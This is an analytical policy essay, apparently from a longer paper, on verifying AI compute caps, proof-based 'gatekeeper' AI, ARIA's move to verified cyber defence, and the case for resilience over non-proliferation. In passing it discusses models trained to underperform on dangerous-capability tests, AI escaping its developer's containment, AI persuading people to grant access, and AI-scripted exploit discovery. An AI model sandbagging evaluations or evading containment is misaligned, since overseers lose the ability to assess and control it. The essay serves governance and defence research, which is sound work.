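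The gap matters for a race to build the most powerful model, but it is much less reassuring for a treaty with a low cap, because a site with the capacity of 7,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 40 hours. Inspectors would therefore have to cover Chinese sites as thoroughly as the larger American ones.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A guarantee that only American companies installed would therefore miss a growing share of the AI that people use. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips doesn't show that China can do without Nvidia, because answering users' questions is less demanding than training a frontier model. American export controls, which limit the chips China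 can buy, give the country another reason to develop its own.

Adding a component might be the quickest way to cover Huawei's Ascend chips. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, the guarantee processor sits in the part that connects the chip to the network. It can treat the chip as a black box, so Huawei would not have to reveal the whole design. Huawei or the data-centre operators would still have to install the processor, presumably on orders from Beijing.

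Existing chips remain a problem for longer than estimates for frontier training suggest. Old H100s may be no use for training the best model of 2031, but 1,000 of them could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. To prevent all training above that level, governments would have to find or modify the chips that companies have already bought. Chips that go missing before registration begins could remain a danger for as long as they work.

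All these methods depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of hardware. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that governments can probably see each other's AI projects now because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change and list trends in computing requirements among the questions that still need research. A check on chips therefore works best if governments introduce it early, while the projects that worry them are still too big to hide.

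### What a proof adds to an inspection

Inspectors can catch chip tampering without mathematical proofs. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner has secretly altered 1,000 of them. Inspectors who open 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided they can recognise the tampering. If the owner alters only 100, the chance falls to 26 per cent in one visit. But 100 H100s would need nearly four months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and four monthly visits would raise the chance to 70 per cent. That is more than the 49 per cent that deters Dalrymple's players from cheating when the accident risk is 15 per cent.

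An inspector cannot learn how an AI system will behave by opening its chips. Without a proof, the inspector has to rely on tests, and a developer could train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. A proof certificate avoids this problem because the inspector only has to check the proof.

Certificates also make repeated checks easier. A laboratory might change its gatekeeper's software every week, while foreign inspectors might visit once a month. If each new version comes with a certificate and the chips attest to which version they are running, the inspectors can check every change remotely and use their visits to look for tampering. Small verified programs have resisted attack well. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attempts to hack real vehicles, including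 a crewed helicopter.

Proofs are useful when rivals want to allow powerful AI to operate and need to agree on which uses are safe. If they can count chips but cannot verify software, they have little choice except to ban whatever they fear. If they could also check each other's gatekeepers, they could let a powerful model run a power grid while keeping it away from everything else. Rivals may not need proofs for a cap on training, since they only have to count chips and operations. Even with proofs, they need other ways to find hidden data centres, show that chips are genuine and persuade governments to let inspectors in.

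## Using verified AI to protect people from unverified AI

Developers who adopt the gatekeeper might be able to protect people from developers who refuse it. Dalrymple and ARIA have proposed two ways to do this. In one, a coalition builds a powerful verified AI before anyone else builds a dangerous unverified one, and uses it to end the acute risk period. In the other, engineers use AI to produce software with proofs of security, and the operators of power grids, hospitals and telephone networks install it so that hostile AI has less to attack. Dalrymple began with the coalition proposal, but ARIA's programme now works on the software.

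### A coalition that ends the danger

Dalrymple described the coalition plan under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), a draft he has since called largely outdated. He would have preferred an AI that people could trust as a virtuous agent. But he feared that someone would build AGI before researchers knew how to make such an AI, so he also wanted a defensive AI to hold off the danger in the meantime.

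The defensive system's specification would cover very little of what people value. It would rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. The system would build "planetary-scale infrastructure" for a fixed period. The specification would count only harm that the system itself caused, because other people might do harm whatever the system did, and no plan could pass if that harm counted. The founding coalition might limit the system's mandate to some number of decades, which would give researchers time to solve more ambitious alignment without permanently settling the world's future.

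Dalrymple left open what the infrastructure would do. To end the acute risk period, it would have to stop all uncontrolled AI projects or make the world able to survive them. Stopping them could mean acting inside countries that never joined the coalition, for instance by disabling their data centres.

The coalition's lead over its nearest unverified rival must also be longer than the delay the gatekeeper causes plus the time the system needs to do its work. Epoch AI estimates that American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the world model and the audit added a year, an American coalition would finish five months behind. If they added only four months, the system would have three months to build its planetary infrastructure. Kolly and Segerie thought the major labs would have to hold back for at least a year. Dalrymple himself later gave a player who adopts safe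 design on their own a 5 per cent chance of winning.

His draft therefore relies on a coalition rather than a single actor. It assumes that the coalition is large enough to carry out the plan and that verification becomes practical early enough to benefit every member. This is weaker than premise 2 of the objection, which requires all capable developers to take part. But if the coalition needs a lead of more than a year, it probably has to include every developer near the frontier, and those are the hardest to recruit.

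Dalrymple expected that if one of his technical assumptions was wrong, people would find out before deploying the system, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is an advantage over building AGI and hoping it is safe. It is less reassuring in a race, because a coalition that uses up its lead on a failed attempt leaves a rival with unverified AI in front. A reader who summarised the plan in the comments on Dalrymple's draft also pointed out that finding a suitable policy is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI.

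### Who agreed to this, and who would try to stop it

A verified system's actions can meet its specification and still be illegitimate. Dalrymple's draft tries to make them legitimate through bargaining among stakeholders, though Kolly and Segerie doubted the politics of such bargaining. Once the stakeholders agree, reviewers receive reports on the proposed plan and on what would happen without it, and a weighted majority decides whether to deploy the system.

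But if the founders leave a government out, or it loses the vote, a foreign AI would be building infrastructure that affects that government's territory and security. The proof would show only that the AI was following an agreement the government had never accepted.

Such a government might also try to prevent the coalition from finishing. Suppose the coalition works behind a gatekeeper and has such a long lead that its rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning by racing, and a 10 per cent chance if it adopts safe design too. With Dalrymple's other values unchanged, the rival's best choice depends on how generous it expects the coalition to be:

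| What the rival expects if the coalition wins | Rival's payoff from racing | Rival's payoff from safe design |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of what the coalition gets | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 10% of what the coalition gets | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The rival holds back from racing only if it expects at least about 52 per cent of what the coalition gets. If it races, the total accident risk rises from 0.6 per cent to about 10 per cent. The game leaves out theft, sabotage and war, which become more attractive to a state that expects to lose almost everything. To avoid provoking its rivals, a coalition would have to promise them a large share and make the promise believable, which comes close to the agreement it was trying to do without.

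### Tegmark's argument against an entente

Some people in the AI industry, including Amodei, have favoured a plan called an entente, in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead in powerful AI and uses its lead to set the terms for everyone else. The physicist Max Tegmark, who proposed the provably compliant chips with Omohundro, calls this a delusion and describes the race to AGI as a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he argues that both sides lose if either builds AGI, because nobody knows how to control it.

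Tegmark concludes that the United States and China should each forbid uncontrollable AI at home out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. They would then share an interest in stopping everyone else from building it. Meanwhile, they could build AI tools that are guaranteed to be controllable. He gives the same advice to people who fear a permanent dictatorship more than extinction, because an AGI that escapes control would not protect anyone's freedom.

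Critics reply that the argument works only if leaders are convinced AGI is uncontrollable. A government that sees a fair chance of controlling it, and is sure its rival will race regardless, may still prefer to race. Some critics think there are already decent plans for aligning AI agents. Others point out that a government could enforce strict standards on consumer products while a military laboratory pursued AGI in secret, so its rival would want inspections and not just reassurance about that government's self-interest. One critic expects better hardware and algorithms to bring dangerous AI within reach of small data centres and then home computers in about ten years, when restraint by two governments would not be enough.

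Tegmark's argument that the race to superintelligence is suicidal is convincing against an entente that has no guarantee, if alignment is hard. Its implications for a coalition with a gatekeeper are less clear. A good enough proof would remove the danger that the winner's own AI would destroy it, but it would leave an ordinary arms race, in which winning is worth a great deal. To Beijing, a verified superintelligence that obeyed Washington would look like an effective weapon. So better verification would make the coalition's plan more provocative, unless its members could also prove to outsiders what the system will not do to them.

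### How ARIA changed course

ARIA's programme began with a more modest version of this aim. In its early description, ARIA planned to build a gatekeeper that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The three areas of work were mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications in the physical world. Within about six months, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, redirected the applications, and broadened the purpose of the tools.

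ARIA stopped the machine-learning area first, in November 2025. It had intended to award £18 million to a single non-profit with strong governance and security. Its archived call offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. In ARIA's interview, he recalls the chief technology officer asking, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed. Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, showed the same trend.

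ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, according to its programme page. Teams from the first round could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. One of these teams, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and was building models with industrial partners. The money for new applications would go to cybersecurity.

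Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper "has become less likely". The programme would therefore concentrate on societal resilience, the ability of infrastructure and institutions to withstand harmful AI that nobody has stopped.

ARIA's documents give separate reasons for these decisions, and only some of them support the objection that a guarantee needs global coordination. ARIA stopped funding specialised machine learning because AI was progressing faster and it expected ordinary models to acquire the same abilities soon. That reason doesn't count against a gatekeeper, since more capable AI, if anything, makes the proofs easier to produce.

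The open availability of dangerous AI is a more serious problem. The physical applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way for companies to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That demonstration matters while companies control access to the most dangerous models, but much less once people can download comparable models and run them themselves. This would be true even if every leading company had promised to adopt the safer approach, as long as one capable developer kept publishing model weights.

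Of Ammann's reasons, the weaker prospects for consensus bear most directly on the objection. She states this judgement in one sentence of her thesis, without evidence, and she wrote it four months before the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Still, she headed the best-funded attempt to build a gatekeeper, and she had stopped planning on the agreement that would make it effective. She continued the research because she thought verification was useful without that agreement.

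The research also moved from checking what a powerful AI does, which was the gatekeeper's job in the original workflow, to proving that software written by unverified AI agents meets its specification. This is far easier, because a specification for a firewall, for example, doesn't have to describe the economy. But the proof no longer limits what the agents might do elsewhere.

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for this work. It planned to fund three to six teams to build verified components, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent team to attack them. Work runs in eight-week cycles. The builders spend six weeks writing and proving a component, the attackers get a week to break it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and picking a new target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, so the test doesn't depend on keeping the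 design secret.

ARIA is now backing eight projects with £22 million. They range from software for containing AI agents to protection for the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA still accepts proposals from builders and reviews them quarterly, although the programme is due to end in late 2027. The programme's mathematical tools will be open, so people in countries with no gatekeeper law can use them too. Proprietary or sensitive parts of some applications may stay closed.

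### Why a proof could help the defender

ARIA's case for verified software starts from an imbalance between attack and defence. Defenders have to secure every way in, while an attacker needs only one chain of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and the defender and the attacker use equally good AI that finds each flaw with a probability of 99 per cent, independently. The defender repairs everything it finds. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed is still

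1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.99)¹⁰⁰,

or about 63 per cent. Better AI helps both sides, and the attacker may still get in.

A proof, by contrast, covers every input at once. ARIA limits the claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which consist of sending bits to a computer. Such an attack succeeds by driving a program into a state its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify the acceptable states and prove that the program never leaves them, an attacker cannot find an input that works.

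The main evidence that this works outside a laboratory comes from HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017 that put verified software in a crewed helicopter. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that expert attackers could not break the flight-control software. ARIA has some interest in the precedent, since its current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led HACMS. The result is impressive but narrow, because a helicopter's critical software is small and changes slowly, and its engineers can say precisely what it must never do.

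The amount of work it takes has kept the method from spreading. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core used in HACMS, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, ten million lines would take about 29,000 person-years. AI has quickly reduced the work needed. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote software with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third.

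By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic did the work with the verification company Theorem, and it also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from a Google project that tests widely used software by running it on large numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). They apply to the compiled code that the computer runs, so they also rule out violations of the proven properties that a compiler introduces when it translates the source code.

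This is the best evidence so far that one group can produce verified defences for everyone. Anyone who uses these libraries can benefit without joining an agreement. However, Anthropic proved only particular security properties, so the libraries can still behave incorrectly in other ways.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Verified replacements will take time, and meanwhile AI keeps finding flaws in the software people already use. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Its successor Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Ammann warns that defenders have a standing backlog of known repairs because, unlike attackers, they are delayed by having to work around old equipment and services that cannot stop.

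Searching for flaws with AI takes little effort. In Ammann's account, a short script prompted the model, with a little expert guidance, to read each file, find something it could exploit and check that the attack worked. If AI finds flaws this easily, the backlog of unfixed flaws can grow even while maintainers keep making repairs.

The backlog strengthens the argument for proofs, since a verified component doesn't need repairs for the kinds of flaw that its proof excludes. But it also exposes a weakness in ARIA's plan, because an operator that takes months to install a small repair won't quickly replace its whole control system. ARIA therefore favours parts that operators can add to old systems, such as verified firewalls. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control have replaced dedicated wires with internet links, and a small verified firewall on those links could protect a lot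 of flawed software.

### What verified software leaves undefended

Even perfect software would stop only some cyberattacks. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve deceiving people or tampering with software before its users receive it. ARIA puts the value of a robust solution at £1 trillion a year or more, but that depends on operators everywhere installing it and criminals not switching methods. An AI that persuades an engineer to hand over a password can enter a verified system as a legitimate user without invalidating the proof.

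AI persuasion is also dangerous when it involves no other computer system. An AI could deceive voters or convince a general that an attack is under way. Engineers can't write a specification for a person's beliefs, and few people would want a government to try.

Pathogens are a separate problem, because once somebody has used an unverified machine to make a virus, people need vaccines, clean air and early warning. The British government seems to treat biological and cyber threats separately. *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* (Collins, 2026) describes a planned laboratory for defence against biological threats that AI makes easier to create, with £200 million in computing credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports separate funding of £130 million for AI cyber defence.

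How much verified software reduces the total danger depends on where hacking comes in an AI's path to catastrophe. If an uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe by attacking infrastructure, releasing a pathogen or provoking a war, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the total risk would be 87.5 per cent. Even if verified software completely prevented the attack on infrastructure, the risk would fall only to 75 per cent.

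If the AI has to break out of its developer's computers before it can do any of these things, and verified containment lets it out only one time in ten, the total risk falls to about 9 per cent. Containment is therefore much more valuable than protecting any single target, and ARIA is right to fund it. But while defenders can protect their own power grid without a rival's consent, containment only works if the developer of the dangerous AI installs it, and a developer that refuses a gatekeeper may well refuse containment too.

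### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should rely on defence anyway. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it without drastic measures. They want policy to focus on resilience, which means preparing to limit the harm from accidents, attacks and sudden advances.

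They reject the alternative, non-proliferation, which covers export controls, licences for powerful AI and bans on open-weight models. Too many organisations already know how to build capable AI, they argue, and the cost of building it keeps falling. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, so governments would need increasingly harsh surveillance to enforce one. Restrictions that did work would leave everybody dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, like the shared flaws that once let worms spread through the world's Windows computers. And if someone leaked a restricted model's weights, society would suddenly need defences it had neglected.

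Narayanan and Kapoor list measures that should help whatever AI turns out to be, including early-warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and incentives for defenders to use AI. Verified firewalls fit this list well. A law requiring every developer to use a gatekeeper would count as non-proliferation, which they argue against, so their argument supports ARIA's new course and weighs against much of the old one.

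Parts of the argument look weaker after the events of 2026. One claim is that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders, but defenders benefit only if they can install repairs before attackers act. The evidence that AI spreads slowly can also count against the argument. Hospitals and other safety-critical organisations, which most need verified software, adopt new technology slowly because mistakes can do serious harm, while criminal gangs don't have safety reviews to slow them down.

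They also argue that defences against bioterrorism will work equally well against terrorists who use AI. The same defences may work, but society may need far more of them. If ten people a year try to release a dangerous pathogen and defences stop 99 per cent of attempts, one attack succeeds every ten years on average. If AI raises the number of attempts to a hundred a year, one succeeds every year.

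The largest disagreement is about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the concept, as usually described, incoherent, and they expect organisations to keep dangerous systems away from important decisions until those systems have proved reliable. They accept that if future AI is a superintelligence, non-proliferation becomes an appealing policy, "possibly even a necessary one". They also admit that some measures they favour, such as open models and more competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

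Verified software protects least well against a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence, which could earn money, hire people and design weapons that no specification mentions, all without exploiting a bug. Resilience might slow it down, which could be valuable if governments used the time to shut it off. But nobody has shown that hardened infrastructure would be enough for people to survive.

ARIA's plan also depends on alignment not being too hard. Its AI agents are supposed to do most of the proving. A checker can reject their false proofs, but it can't detect a danger they have quietly left out of the specification. Ammann therefore lists as an open question whether the programme should assume frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.
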